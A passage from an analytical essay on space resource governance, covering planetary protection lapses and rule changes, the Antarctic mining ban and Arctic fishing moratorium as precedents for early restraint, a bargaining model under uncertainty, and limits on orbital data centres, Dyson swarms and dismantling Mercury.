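Internal review is less reliable when a project is under pressure. In 2011 engineers opened a sterile box of drill bits for NASA's Curiosity rover without first consulting the agency's planetary protection officer. NASA then moved the rover to a less demanding category and ruled out landing sites with ice within reach. This was a sensible way to limit the damage, but it changed the mission's category to fit what the engineers had already done.

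### Undisclosed tardigrades and an unsterilised car

Private missions have tested the system differently, because their owners may not share the scientists' interest. The Israeli lander Beresheet, which crashed on the Moon in April 2019, carried a digital archive from the Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit. That August, the foundation's founder, Nova Spivack, revealed that it had added thousands of dried tardigrades, animals about half a millimetre long that can survive for years without water. Spivack had not told the lander's operators. *Introduction & Bibliography*, from a space ethics forum hosted by the International Space Science Institute, lists "I'm the first space pirate!", an article on the incident.

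The tardigrades could not have grown on the Moon and may not have survived the crash. COSPAR required records of organisms sent there but set no limit on them, so the failure was in not disclosing the tardigrades. Nobody appears to have faced a penalty. Reviewers can assess only what a payload's owner declares, so they would also miss a mining experiment that a company hid aboard a lander.

In February 2018 SpaceX tested its Falcon Heavy rocket by launching Elon Musk's Tesla, which had not been sterilised, into an orbit around the Sun that extends past the orbit of Mars. The car was not supposed to reach Mars, so the concern was an accidental impact. The astronomer Hanno Rein and two colleagues simulated its path and estimated the chance of a collision within a million years at about 6% for Earth and 2.5% for Venus. The car was probably harmless to Mars, but NASA's planetary protection rules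 did not apply to it because the flight was private.

### What a launch licence covers

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty requires governments to supervise their companies in space, and in the United States most of that supervision happens before launch. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviews private payloads, consults NASA and other agencies, and can refuse any payload that would threaten public safety, national security or the country's international obligations. Article IX is such an obligation, so the FAA could insist on COSPAR's limits, though no American statute requires it to. The FAA licenses launch and re-entry, but no regulator has clear general authority over what a private craft does on another planet.

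A US executive order of August 2025 directed the Commerce Department to propose a process for authorising activities that existing licences do not clearly cover. Depending on its terms, the process could close this gap or approve missions quickly without closing it, since the order's main purpose was to speed up commercial spaceflight. Britain's Outer Space Act of 1986 more explicitly allows the government to require licence holders to prevent contamination of outer space.

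### Looser rules for the Moon, new ones for Mars

NASA issued new directives for the Moon and Mars in July 2020 (Rivers, 2020, *NASA Unveils New Planetary Protection Directives for Moon, Mars Missions*). The lunar directive relaxed requirements for most of the surface but kept more of them at the poles and in permanently shadowed craters, where ice may preserve ancient chemistry. COSPAR adopted a similar division in 2021.

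By March 2026 NASA's planetary protection office considered biological exploration of the Moon finished. Biological payloads are no longer a concern there, and missions need not report on biological cleanliness, according to *Office of Planetary Protection Update* (Benardini, Lalime and Spry, 2026). A mission could now carry live organisms such as tardigrades if it declared them. NASA still wants landers to report organic chemicals, with a full inventory near the poles, but it sets no limit on them. One reason is that exhaust and leaking gases could leave impurities in the ice that later missions could turn into water and fuel.

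Mars is harder to protect because of plans to send people there. SpaceX wants to land crews in its Starship, which is about 50 metres long and 9 metres across. Its outer skin alone covers roughly 1,400 square metres, so at 300 spores per square metre it would exceed the total limit of 300,000 spores. Each passenger would also bring tens of trillions of bacteria. COSPAR insists that planetary protection goals "should not be relaxed to accommodate a human mission to Mars", but accepts that a crew cannot do everything inside sealed systems. It asks for robots to examine a site before people enter it, for continued monitoring of microbes, and for a way to quarantine the crew.

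By January 2026, NASA had cancelled its 2020 directive on crewed Mars missions. Its planetary protection office then argued that the current requirements did not suit crewed missions, very large robotic craft or missions that use Martian resources. *NASA Establishes Mars Forward Operational Risk and Contamination Evaluation (M-FORCE) Tiger Team* (Cowing, 2026) reproduces NASA's August 2026 call for outside experts to re-examine the risks and the cleaning practices that date from the Viking missions. NASA chose the team in September.

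The administrator, Jared Isaacman, acted before the experts had finished their findings. In a directive published on 29 September, he ordered an immediate return to a limit of 1 in 10,000 on each mission's chance of contamination, in place of detailed spore rules. Missions searching for life keep their existing requirements. *Planetary Protection Directive From NASA Administrator Isaacman* (Cowing, 2026) reproduces the directive, in which Isaacman also asks for recommendations by December 2026 and tells staff to work with partners such as COSPAR "without presuming commitments or timelines". In late October the experts were still preparing their findings, which NASA expected within weeks, according to *M-FORCE Tiger Team Meets To Modernize Planetary Protection* (Cowing, 2026).

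*COSPAR Panel On Planetary Protection Endorses Proposed Update* (Cowing, 2026) reports that COSPAR's panel endorsed a similar option for Mars, also on 29 September, after a year of consultation. Mission teams could either meet the spore limits or use a model to show that the chance of contamination is no more than 1 in 10,000 over 50 years. COSPAR's bureau still had to approve the change.

The new limit is not obviously weaker, because COSPAR derived the spore limits from the same probability. But a mission could carry many more spores if its model showed that few would escape, survive and grow. Another agency can repeat a spore count, whereas it may have no good way to test an estimate of how far Martian wind carries bacteria. A limit per mission also does nothing to cap the total. If each mission used its full allowance, 100 missions would have about a 1% chance of contaminating Mars at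 least once:

1 − (0.9999)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01

For 1,000 missions, the chance of contamination would be nearly 10%. A company that planned to send fleets could comply on every mission and still make contamination fairly likely.

### Restraining a side effect

Planetary protection is a weaker precedent for a resource moratorium than its long record suggests. COSPAR asked agencies to clean the spacecraft they sent to Mars, never to stay away. Cleaning usually took a few per cent of the budget and made the scientific results the agencies wanted more reliable. A moratorium would require states and companies to give up the ice, metal or territory itself, and whoever broke the rule first would gain the most, so few would comply out of self-interest.

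Even the strictest limits on Mars allow access under certain conditions. NASA's Phoenix lander dug into Martian ice in 2008 with a robotic arm that engineers had sterilised and kept in a protective wrapping until landing. Crews will want much more ice than Phoenix dug up, for drinking water and fuel, and some of it may lie where Earth microbes could grow. A contamination rule could restrict the use of that ice. NASA began rewriting its rules before any crew was ready to land.

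The procedures used for planetary protection would transfer to an interim restraint on space resources better than the motives behind them. American, Chinese and Russian specialists agree on common numerical standards through COSPAR, and agencies show their plans to outsiders before launch. The restraint would need both practices, along with a way to detect undeclared cargo and a penalty for carrying it.

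## Antarctic mining and Arctic fishing bans agreed before exploitation

Governments have occasionally agreed to leave a resource alone altogether, which planetary protection never required of space agencies. They agreed to ban mining in Antarctica in 1991, before anyone had found a deposit worth mining, and to bar commercial fishing in the central Arctic Ocean in 2018, before any fleet had gone there. Both agreements seem to support the common claim that restraint is easiest to agree on before anyone can exploit the resource. Almost nothing in space can be exploited yet. The claim is probably right, but some of the conditions that make an early agreement easy also make it weak.

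### The freeze on territorial claims

By the 1950s seven countries claimed parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Some of the claims overlapped, and other countries recognised none of them. The United States and the Soviet Union each maintained what Arctic Portal's *International Agreements* calls a "basis of claim", meaning that they might make a claim later. The twelve countries that signed the Antarctic Treaty in December 1959 could not settle these disputes, so they suspended them.

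Article IV, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The Antarctic Treaty*, lets a country join the treaty without giving up its own claim or recognising anyone else's. While the treaty is in force, nobody may make a new claim or enlarge an old one, and nothing anyone does in Antarctica can support or weaken a claim. Since before the treaty, the United States has run a station at the South Pole, where most of the claims meet, without gaining any title there. The Outer Space Treaty included a similar rule eight years after the Antarctic Treaty, and could go further because nobody had claims on the Moon to protect.

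Article IV has survived a war between two countries with overlapping Antarctic claims. Argentina and the United Kingdom fought over the Falkland Islands in 1982, and both stayed in the treaty. It probably helped that neither had to concede anything in Antarctica, and that neither could have improved its legal position by sending more people there.

### Australia and France reject regulated mining

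The 1959 Antarctic Treaty did not mention minerals. In 1977 its consultative parties, the members that conduct substantial research in Antarctica and make the decisions, urged everyone to observe an interim restraint on mineral exploration and mining while they negotiated rules. The formal negotiations took six years and produced the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities, which governments adopted in Wellington in June 1988. It would have allowed mining under strict environmental conditions, but only in areas that member states had agreed by consensus to open.

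The convention could not enter into force without all seven claimants. Five had signed by May 1989, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Australia Advocates `Wilderness' Status for Antarctica*, but Australia and France had not. On 22 May the Australian prime minister, Bob Hawke, and two of his ministers announced that Australia would not sign and would seek a complete ban on mining instead. France's prime minister, Michel Rocard, had already expressed doubts, and in August the two governments jointly proposed the ban.

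Environmental groups had argued that any mechanism for permitting mining, however strict, would lead to mining (Anderson, *Antarctic Treaty Talks Break Down As Scientists Debate Impact Of Mining*). Two oil spills early in 1989 strengthened their case. The Argentine supply ship Bahía Paraíso ran aground and spilled oil off the Antarctic Peninsula, and the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled much more in Alaska.

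Australia was taking a risk. In *Protection of the Antarctic Environment*, Hawke, Evans and Richardson (1989) conceded that the convention was "very much better than no protective regime of any kind" and noted that the existing moratorium applied only until the convention's "timely entry into force". If the convention never entered into force, nobody could say with confidence how long the moratorium would last, and they promised to work for a stronger basis for it. An interim restraint for space should likewise provide for the possibility that the permanent regime never takes effect.

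The gap did no harm in this case. Governments negotiated the Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty, usually called the Madrid Protocol, in just under a year and adopted it on 4 October 1991. The minerals convention received 19 signatures but no ratifications, according to the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade. Governments probably would not have reversed course so quickly if companies had already held mining licences and spent money on them.

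### The mining ban and its terms after 2048

Article 7 of the *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991) bans "any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research". Many people believe that the ban expires in 2048. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* explains that it has no end date, and that the belief comes from a clause that makes a review easier to call 50 years after the protocol entered into force, which it did on 14 January 1998. The rules for lifting the ban are:

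- Until January 2048, all the consultative parties, now 29, would have to agree.
- After that, any one of them can demand a review conference.
- The conference can adopt an amendment by a majority of the protocol's parties, but the majority must include three-quarters of the 26 states that were consultative parties in 1991, which means at least 20 of them.
- The amendment takes effect only when three-quarters of the current consultative parties have ratified it, including all 26 from 1991.
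- The ban continues in any case unless a binding legal regime for mining is in force.

Any of the 26 could therefore keep the ban in place by declining to ratify. But if a conference adopts an amendment to the ban and the amendment has not taken effect within three years, any party may withdraw from the protocol on two years' notice. If a conference voted in 2049 to allow mining, a government could use this provision to be free of the ban by 2054. Seven of the 26 could prevent such a withdrawal by voting against the amendment at the conference.

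The United States insisted on the withdrawal clause. It would accept an indefinite ban but not a permanent one, according to the South African news outlet Daily Maverick (2024). The chief US delegate, Curtis Bohlen, said, "We should not foreclose the right of future generations to make decisions." Advocates of restraint in space use almost the same argument for holding back, since using up a resource also forecloses decisions.

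The protocol's monitoring and dispute settlement are much stronger than the Outer Space Treaty's. Consultative parties can send observers into every part of one another's stations, and onto ships and aircraft at places where they load or unload people or cargo in Antarctica. If two parties cannot settle a dispute about the ban within 12 months, either can take it to an arbitral tribunal, or to the International Court of Justice if both have chosen that court. But the protocol sets no penalty for ignoring a ruling, and no tribunal may decide who owns the territory.

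The weak point of the Antarctic mining ban is its exception for scientific research. Daily Maverick (2023) described voyages by the Karpinsky, a ship belonging to the Russian geological company Rosgeo, to study the mineral potential of the Southern Ocean. Critics regard this as prospecting, but Russia can call it science because both use much the same equipment. The Antarctic Treaty helps distinguish them by requiring countries to announce expeditions in advance and make scientific results freely available, whereas a prospector would normally keep the results secret. A rule that allowed scientific surveys of asteroids but forbade claims to them would need a similar test.

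### The central Arctic fisheries agreement

Ice used to cover the central Arctic Ocean all year, so nobody could fish there. The retreating ice uncovered part of a high-seas area of about 2.8 million square kilometres, roughly the size of the Mediterranean according to NOAA Fisheries. Any country may fish on the high seas, and no rules limited the catch in most of this area. *The Central Arctic Ocean fisheries moratorium* (Calderwood and Ulmer, 2023) calls the resulting agreement the first binding multilateral one to protect an area from commercial fishing before any had begun.

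Ten parties signed the Central Arctic Ocean fisheries agreement in Ilulissat, Greenland, on 3 October 2018. They were the five states whose waters surround the area (Canada, Denmark for Greenland and the Faroe Islands, Norway, Russia and the United States), together with China, the European Union, Iceland, Japan and South Korea. The second group mattered because its members have large fleets that fish far from home. The agreement entered into force on 25 June 2021, after China became the last to ratify.

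The *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean*, published in full by Fisheries and Oceans Canada, allows parties to let their ships fish commercially only under conservation measures adopted by a regional fisheries body or by the parties themselves. In practice, this stops commercial fishing until governments have agreed on how to manage it. The agreement permits small-scale exploratory fishing under rules that the parties had three years to write.

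The agreement requires the parties to use the pause to study whether the area has, or will have, fish stocks that fleets could harvest sustainably, and how fishing would affect the ecosystem. It gave them two years to set up a joint research programme for this, and scientists from all the parties must meet at least every two years and share data. The parties then decide, by consensus, whether to start negotiating a permanent fisheries body.

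The Arctic agreement's first term lasts 16 years, until June 2037. It then renews for five years at a time unless any party formally objects, so a single objection ends it. In Antarctica, by contrast, a single refusal to ratify can preserve the mining ban. A party can also leave the Arctic agreement at any time on six months' notice.

Even with no fishing industry to oppose it, the agreement took about a decade to negotiate. American diplomats raised the idea with Canada and Russia in 2008 and 2009 but found little interest, because Russian officials did not expect fish to move so far north. The United States closed its own Arctic waters to commercial fishing in 2009 before asking others to hold back. The five coastal states first settled for a non-binding declaration, which Russia's invasion of Crimea delayed until 2015. Negotiators then argued about who would run the science. The European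 Union proposed a European-based organisation, while Japan, South Korea and China wanted equal standing, and they compromised on the joint programme. The three Asian countries also wanted the status that came with membership, because they are only observers at the Arctic Council, the region's main forum.

### The Donut Hole

Several of these governments had learned from a failure in the Bering Sea. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, coastal states took control of fishing within 200 nautical miles of their shores, which left a pocket of high seas between Alaska and Russia known as the Donut Hole. Fleets pushed out of US and Soviet waters found a large stock of pollock there.

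| Year | Reported pollock catch, tonnes |
|---|---|
| 1984 | 181,200 |
| 1986 | 1,039,800 |
| 1989 | 1,447,600 |
| 1991 | 293,400 |
| 1992 | 10,000 |
| 1993 | 1,957 |

American fisheries managers called unsuccessfully for a moratorium in 1988, when catches were near their peak. Calderwood and Ulmer write that the fishing countries saw the request as self-serving, because neither the United States nor the Soviet Union had closed its own pollock fishery. Some experts also thought the stock was still large. Governments halted fishing in 1993, after the 1992 catch was less than 1% of the peak, and began signing the *Convention on the Conservation and Management of Pollock Resources* (1994) in June 1994. The convention generally keeps the area closed until the stock reaches 1.67 million tonnes. NOAA Fisheries estimated the stock at about 183,000 tonnes in 2009. *An Empty Donut Hole* calls the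 pollock collapse the most spectacular fishery collapse in North American history.

Norway and Russia had a similar experience with cod in the "Loophole", an area of high seas in the Barents Sea. Iceland's fleet resisted boycotts and diplomatic pressure for years while the fishing was good. Iceland accepted a deal in 1999, after catches fell steeply.

In both places, governments agreed once there was little left to give up. Agreement therefore depends less on timing than on how much governments must give up. They give up little before anyone can exploit a resource or after it has gone, so agreement is hardest in between. A late agreement on fishing at least gives the stock a chance to recover, but a late agreement on lunar ice would protect nothing, because the ice would not grow back.

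Current fishing in Antarctic waters contrasts with the mining ban on land. An international commission manages the fishing by consensus. Heath (2026) reported in *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* that in October 2026 its members failed for the tenth year running to agree on a new marine reserve. *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* (Heilprin, 2026) describes growing pressure to expand the harvest. Existing fishing gives some members something to lose, but it does not make agreement impossible. In 2016 the same commission created a large reserve in the Ross Sea, where ships already caught toothfish.

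The Arctic success was also not fully independent of the Donut Hole. David Balton, who led the American effort on the Arctic, had worked on the pollock negotiations as a young lawyer, and the former chief Soviet negotiator later helped to change opinion in Russia. They could point to the pollock collapse, which everyone remembered. Governments negotiating over the first settlement of other stars would have no earlier failure of that kind to learn from.

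### The veil of uncertainty

Early agreement is easier partly because the parties give up little, and partly because nobody yet knows who will win. The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan developed the second idea in *The Reason of Rules* (1985). People who know how a rule will affect them bargain for their own advantage, but people who don't know have a selfish reason to choose a rule they could live with on either side. Brennan and Buchanan called this a veil of uncertainty. It resembles the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, but Rawls asked people to imagine not knowing their place in society, whereas Brennan and Buchanan's negotiators really do not know how they will fare. The political scientist Oran Young applied the idea to international agreements on natural resources and the environment.

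In a small example, two states each have 1 unit of resources, and 100 more are at stake. Without an agreement, one state will take all 100. Each state's utility (how much it values an outcome) is the natural logarithm of the resources it ends up with, ln(1 + gain), so extra units matter less the more it already has. Going from 1 unit to 51 adds 3.93 to a state's utility, but going from 51 to 101 adds only 0.68.

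If the odds are even:

gamble: ½ × ln(101) + ½ × ln(1) ≈ 2.31

equal split: ln(51) ≈ 3.93

Both states prefer the split by a wide margin and sign. Each would accept as few as 9 units to avoid the gamble.

Now suppose that one state has a 90% chance of winning. Its gamble is worth 0.9 × ln(101), or about 4.15, so it turns down an equal split. It will still sign if it gets at least 63 of the 100 units, because ln(64) is about 4.16. The weaker state would accept almost anything. The room for a deal shrinks as the race becomes more predictable:

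| Favourite's chance of winning | Least the favourite accepts | Least its rival accepts | Units left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9 | 9 | 82 |
| 75% | 31 | 2 | 67 |
| 90% | 63 | 0.6 | 37 |
| 99% | 95 | 0.05 | 4.5 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 0 |

The favourite would accept an equal split until its chance of winning passed about 85%. The parties therefore don't have to be completely uncertain about who will win, and a moderate lead need not prevent a fair agreement. Once the winner is known, it gets 4.62 by keeping everything and 3.93 by sharing equally, so it gains by refusing any split, including one it has already signed. Whether anything could make the winner keep the agreement is a separate problem, and an especially hard one if the winner is a state with a large lead in AI.

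*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies the same reasoning to the United States and China. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect both to prefer a guaranteed 20% of power and resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything.

That expectation depends on the shape of the utility function. If utility is instead linear, the hundredth unit is worth as much as the first. At even odds, the gamble and the equal split are then both worth 50, so neither state has a reason to sign. At odds of 90 to 10, the favourite demands 90 and its rival demands 10. The two demands add up to 100 whatever the odds, so the states gain from an agreement only if it avoids waste from the contest itself. If racing would waste 10 of the 100 units, they have 10 to share.

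A government that wants safety and prosperity for its own population probably gets steeply diminishing returns from space resources, since its citizens would hardly notice the difference between a thousand star systems and two thousand. Returns are much closer to linear for a movement that wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with whatever it values, or for a leader who cares mainly about having more than a rival. The strength of the case for an early bargain over space depends on which of these is likely to be negotiating.

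Uncertainty about who will benefit also affects how long a restraint should last. Brennan and Buchanan argued that people find it harder to predict their own interests under a long-lasting rule. A five-year pause may therefore be harder to agree on fair terms than a fifty-year one, because everyone can guess who will be ahead in five years. But a party that guesses wrong loses less under a short pause. Research can also reduce the uncertainty. If the Arctic programme finds a valuable fish stock, each government will learn how much it is giving up.

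### Why early agreements can be weak

Governments may have signed these agreements because they were behind a veil of ignorance and did not know who would benefit, or because they did not expect anyone to benefit while they were in office. None of these cases cleanly separates the two explanations. In 1989 Peter Wilkniss, who ran the American polar research programme, pointed out that Antarctica had no known mineral resources and predicted that nobody would mine there within 20 or even 50 years (reported in the New Zealand newspaper article *Ice convention ‘closes a gap’*). The parties to the Arctic agreement wrote in its preamble that commercial fishing was unlikely to become viable in the near future. There was also little uncertainty about who would benefit in the Arctic, because countries with distant-water fleets could guess that they would do much of the fishing.

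Promises made before exploitation begins are also easy to leave vague. Negotiators in Madrid could exempt scientific research without settling where it ends and prospecting begins, because no valuable deposit depended on the answer. MacAskill's proposed clause on travel beyond the solar system will be just as easy to leave vague. It might pass because few people are paying attention to the subject, but for the same reason few governments would have thought about how to enforce it.

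Negotiating early also does not guarantee that the major space powers will join. Governments adopted the Moon Agreement in 1979, decades before anyone could mine the Moon, but the United States, Russia and China have not joined it.

An early agreement still changes what a government has to do to exploit the resource. A country that wanted to mine Antarctica today would have to break a treaty with inspections and compulsory arbitration, and its rivals would have legal grounds to object. How well this restrains governments will become clear only when somebody finds something valuable. The Arctic agreement may be tested first. By 2020 pollock were moving north as the water warmed, and Russia was preparing to open a commercial fishery in the Chukchi Sea, just south of the area it covers. If the fish keep moving north, any party that wants to catch them can object to renewal before June 2037,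 or withdraw with six months' notice and start fishing sooner.

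## Limits on satellite swarms, dismantling planets and capturing the Sun's energy

No treaty limits how much solar energy a country or company may collect in space, or how much of a planet it may take apart to do so. No one yet collects enough to affect anyone else, so an agreement on limits would require little sacrifice, but that may be changing. In November 2026, an American regulator gave SpaceX permission to put up to a million data centres in orbit, which the company describes as a start on using the Sun's full power.

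### A million data centres in orbit

An orbital data centre is a satellite that carries computer chips and runs them on solar power. On 30 January 2026 SpaceX applied to the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites' use of radio frequencies, to operate up to one million of them. The FCC's *Space Bureau Accepts for Filing SpaceX’s Application for Orbital Data Centers* (2026) quotes the company's long-term aim of becoming "a Kardashev II-level civilization". The term comes from the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev, who in 1964 ranked civilisations by their energy use. A civilisation at the second level uses the entire energy output of its star.

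Three days after applying, SpaceX acquired xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which raised the combined business's reported value to $1.25 trillion, according to Scientific American. Fortune (2026) reported that Musk described the mission as now "scaling to make a sentient sun" and estimated that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within two to three years. Telecompetitor describes his plan to launch satellites that supply 100 kilowatts of computing power per ton, so launching a million tons would add 100 gigawatts (GW) each year. TechRepublic's *Elon Musk’s SpaceX Merges With xAI in $1.25T Deal* describes a later stage, in which factories on the Moon would send 500 to 1,000 terawatts of AI satellites into deep space each year.

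A thousand terawatts is about 60 times humanity's present energy production, but only about one part in 380 billion of the Sun's output. If SpaceX added 1,000 terawatts of capacity every year, it would need about 380 billion years to capture all of that output. The Kardashev aim is therefore realistic only if the factories also build more factories.

The FCC approved the constellation, now called Starmind, on 25 November. SpaceX had asked for an exemption from deployment deadlines, but SpacePolicyOnline's *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers* (2026) lists four: one satellite by November 2033, 10% of the total by 2035, half by 2038 and the rest by 2040. The percentages match the international milestones for low-orbit constellations.

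GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) explains that the FCC accepted SpaceX's debris plan for two of the six altitude bands, both below 600 kilometres. For the other four, the company must file a final plan before it launches anything. The FCC also deferred a request to retire some satellites into other orbits, including orbits around the Sun, instead of burning them up in the atmosphere.

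The licence caps the number of satellites, but at the number SpaceX requested, and the company must keep building to retain the licence. The FCC ruled that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. The American Astronomical Society, which had hoped for some protection, said it was "disheartened and dismayed". SpacePolicyOnline notes that nine companies are planning such constellations. No American or international agency is responsible for deciding how many satellites there should be in total.

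### Whether orbital data centres would pay

Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) concludes that whether we do depends mostly on the cost of launch. A solar panel in an orbit that follows the line between day and night gets nearly constant sunlight, so it produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on Earth. But launching it cost roughly $1,500 per kilogram in early 2026.

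| Launch cost per kilogram | What Forethought expects |
|---|---|
| $250 | Solar power in orbit costs the same as continuous off-grid solar power on Earth |
| $100 | A whole orbital data centre costs about the same as one on Earth |
| $50 | Solar power in orbit is cheaper than any present energy source on Earth |

Forethought estimates that one gigawatt of computing over five years would cost $37.6 billion on Earth with a grid connection. In orbit, it would cost $48.2 billion at the $250 launch price, $35.0 billion at $100 and $30.3 billion at $50. Chips and other computing hardware account for $25.6 billion in every case. Cooling is a modest expense, although nobody has flown radiators of the kind Forethought assumes. Repairs are a bigger problem, because no technician can replace a failed chip in orbit. If 9% of chips fail each year, 0.91⁵, or about 62%, still work after five years.

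The $100 price depends on Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket. Forethought assumes each Starship costs $90 million to build. If both stages fly ten times, construction costs $9 million per flight. Refurbishment and operations add $5 million, for a total of $14 million per flight, or about $93 per kilogram with 150 tonnes aboard. As of early 2026, SpaceX had reflown a booster but never an upper stage.

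Forethought thinks that, if AI does not transform the economy first, orbital data centres are unlikely to provide a meaningful share of computing before 2030 but could house much of the new capacity built in the decade after. BCG, a consultancy, is more pessimistic. It estimates that orbital data centres would cost 2.5 to 3 times as much as data centres on Earth today and considers them unlikely to compete on cost. In Forethought's median case, they are only 7% cheaper than grid-powered ones, and this relies on hardware 17% lighter than its equivalent on Earth, so a few disappointments could reverse the result.

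If launch prices fall to around $100, within a few years a limit on collecting solar power in orbit might have to restrict a business with investors, customers and several hundred billion dollars of hardware.

### Dismantling Mercury to build a Dyson swarm

In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson suggested that an advanced civilisation might surround its star to capture all its energy. *On the resolution of a weak Fermi paradox* (2021) describes the structure as a thin spherical shell. No known material is strong enough for a rigid shell of that size, so engineers usually discuss a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate collectors that each orbit the Sun.

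The best-known construction plan is from 2013. Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours*, wanted to know whether a civilisation could power launches to other galaxies, and proposed dismantling Mercury for the material. Mercury is rich in metal, has almost no atmosphere, and is close to the Sun. The plan works as follows:

1. Automated machines on Mercury mine rock and use solar power to throw it into space.
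2. Factories turn the material into collectors and place them in orbit around the Sun.
3. The collectors send power back to Mercury.
4. The miners use this power to remove material faster, which provides more collectors.

Armstrong and Sandberg assume that collectors convert a third of the sunlight they receive, and that a tenth of the resulting energy goes into lifting material while the rest goes into processing or is wasted. They also assume that half of Mercury's material is suitable for collectors, and that it takes five years to turn rock into a working collector in the right orbit. On these assumptions, dismantling Mercury takes 31 years, and most of the material leaves in the last few.

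The energy requirement is easy to check. A planet's gravitational binding energy is the minimum energy needed to pull all of it apart against its own gravity. For a planet of uniform density with mass M and radius R, it is:

3GM² ÷ 5R = 3 × (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹) × (3.30 × 10²³)² ÷ (5 × 2.44 × 10⁶) ≈ 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules

This matches the figure that IFLScience quotes from a description of the scheme. Mercury's dense core makes the true value slightly higher. Dividing by the Sun's output gives:

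1.8 × 10³⁰ J ÷ 3.8 × 10²⁶ W ≈ 4,700 seconds, or just under 80 minutes

With the losses that Armstrong and Sandberg assume, a swarm that caught 1% of the sunlight could supply the binding energy in about 160 days. The work would therefore not require the Sun's whole output, which nobody would have at the start.

### Which assumptions carry the result

The efficiency of the collectors hardly matters. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square metre of collector receives about 9,100 watts and delivers about 3,000. If half of Mercury went into a complete swarm, each square metre would weigh 3.9 kilograms and require miners to lift 7.8 kilograms of rock. Lifting the rock takes about 9 megajoules per kilogram, or 90 with processing and losses, so each square metre requires roughly 700 megajoules. The collector produces that much energy in less than three days. A collector ten times less efficient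 would still need only about a month, compared with the five years it takes to build.

How fast the factories multiply matters far more. If a million tonnes of machinery lands on Mercury and the total mass it has processed doubles at a steady rate, it needs about 48 doublings to process the whole planet.

| Time to double | Time to consume Mercury |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 4 years |
| 8 months | 32 years |
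| 1 year | 48 years |
| 5 years | 240 years |
| 20 years | 960 years |

A result of 31 years therefore corresponds to a doubling time of about eight months. Sustaining that rate would require machines that make every part of themselves, including their chips, from Mercury's materials with almost no supplies from Earth. Nobody has built a factory that can do this. The world economy doubles in a little over 20 years, and at that rate the job would take about a thousand years. But MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that robotic industry could double every few years, which would shorten the job to centuries, or even every few months, which would shorten it to a decade or two.

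Heat is a second difficulty. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, thequantummilkman criticises the scheme as "exploratory engineering", the study of machines that physics might allow but nobody can yet build. By a rough calculation, lifting the planet in one year would take an average of 5.7 × 10²² watts. If waste heat equal to a tenth of that stayed on Mercury, the surface would have to reach about 6,000°C to radiate it away, hotter than the surface of the Sun. Keeping the ground below about 700°C would make the work take more than a thousand years. Builders could partly avoid this by launching the rock while it was hot and processing it in orbit, but the machinery on the surface would have to survive the heat.

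The 31-year figure suggests that energy supply would not prevent the project, but it is poor evidence of how long the project would take. However, a swarm might not need so much of Mercury. Collectors a tenth as heavy would generate the same power using about 5% of the planet.

### The one-eighth rule

In their 2019 paper *How Much of the Solar System Should We Leave as Wilderness?*, astrophysicist Martin Elvis and philosopher Tony Milligan proposed a general limit under which humanity could use at most one eighth of the solar system's exploitable material. They did not consider this harsh, since by their estimate an eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times Earth's known reserves of iron ore.

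The limit is one eighth because, if the total amount used keeps doubling, it takes only three more doublings to use everything. With a doubling time of 20 years, people who reached the limit would have 60 years to stop, and to change an economy that had come to depend on growth. If the total doubled every year, they would have three years, which is less time than the COPUOS working group on mining has already spent on non-binding principles.

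The general formula is:

warning time = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ fraction allowed)

To get 60 years of warning with annual doubling, governments would have to set the limit at 1/2⁶⁰ of the material, about a billionth of a billionth, which would amount to a ban. For 20 years of warning, the limit would be about one millionth. A limit of one eighth is sensible for an economy that grows at roughly today's rate, but much too high for one run by self-replicating machines.

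The rule also depends on which total the one-eighth limit applies to. Elvis and Milligan worked mainly with iron in asteroids. If a treaty counted the mass of all the planets, Jupiter would make up most of the total, and one eighth would equal about 1,000 Mercurys. A company could then dismantle every rocky planet, including Earth, without reaching the limit. Separate limits for each planet and each class of asteroid would prevent that.

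A limit on total use also fails to divide the permitted share among countries. If the first to arrive may take the whole eighth, the rule preserves a wilderness but gives everyone a reason to hurry. Governments would need to agree on quotas as well, which is usually the hard part of such negotiations.

### Triggers and caps on power

MacAskill's trigger, a space economy 1% of the size of Earth's, could take effect too early or too late. The Space Foundation, an American non-profit, put the space economy at $613 billion in 2024, which is more than half a per cent of world output. Most of that is satellite services and equipment that people use on the ground. Forethought's median estimate is that 100 GW of orbital data centres would cost about $700 billion a year over five years. That would bring the total above 1%, although the satellites would use no material from beyond Earth and collect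 a negligible part of the Sun's light. Conversely, a factory on Mercury that sold nothing might barely appear in economic statistics. A trigger based on physical quantities, such as tonnes of material processed off Earth or watts collected there, would work better.

In his Forethought essay, MacAskill also suggests limiting how much new generating capacity countries add each year. The United States could pledge to build only a certain amount and keep to it, and China could do the same in response. Neither would have to trust the other for long, because each could resume building if the other cheated. He thinks this might hold because almost nobody in power wants extremely fast growth, which would threaten their own position. This is more plausible for power stations on Earth, which are slow to build, than for a swarm, where a few months of undetected cheating could bring a large lead.

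Governments could instead cap the total power that anyone generates in space. One natural level is 170,000 terawatts, the amount of sunlight that reaches Earth. This would let generation grow to about 10,000 times present human energy production. Generation would still have to double about 30 more times to reach the Sun's full output, so even annual doubling would leave three decades of warning. A cap can allow both growth and early warning because the Sun's output is so much larger than anything people currently need.

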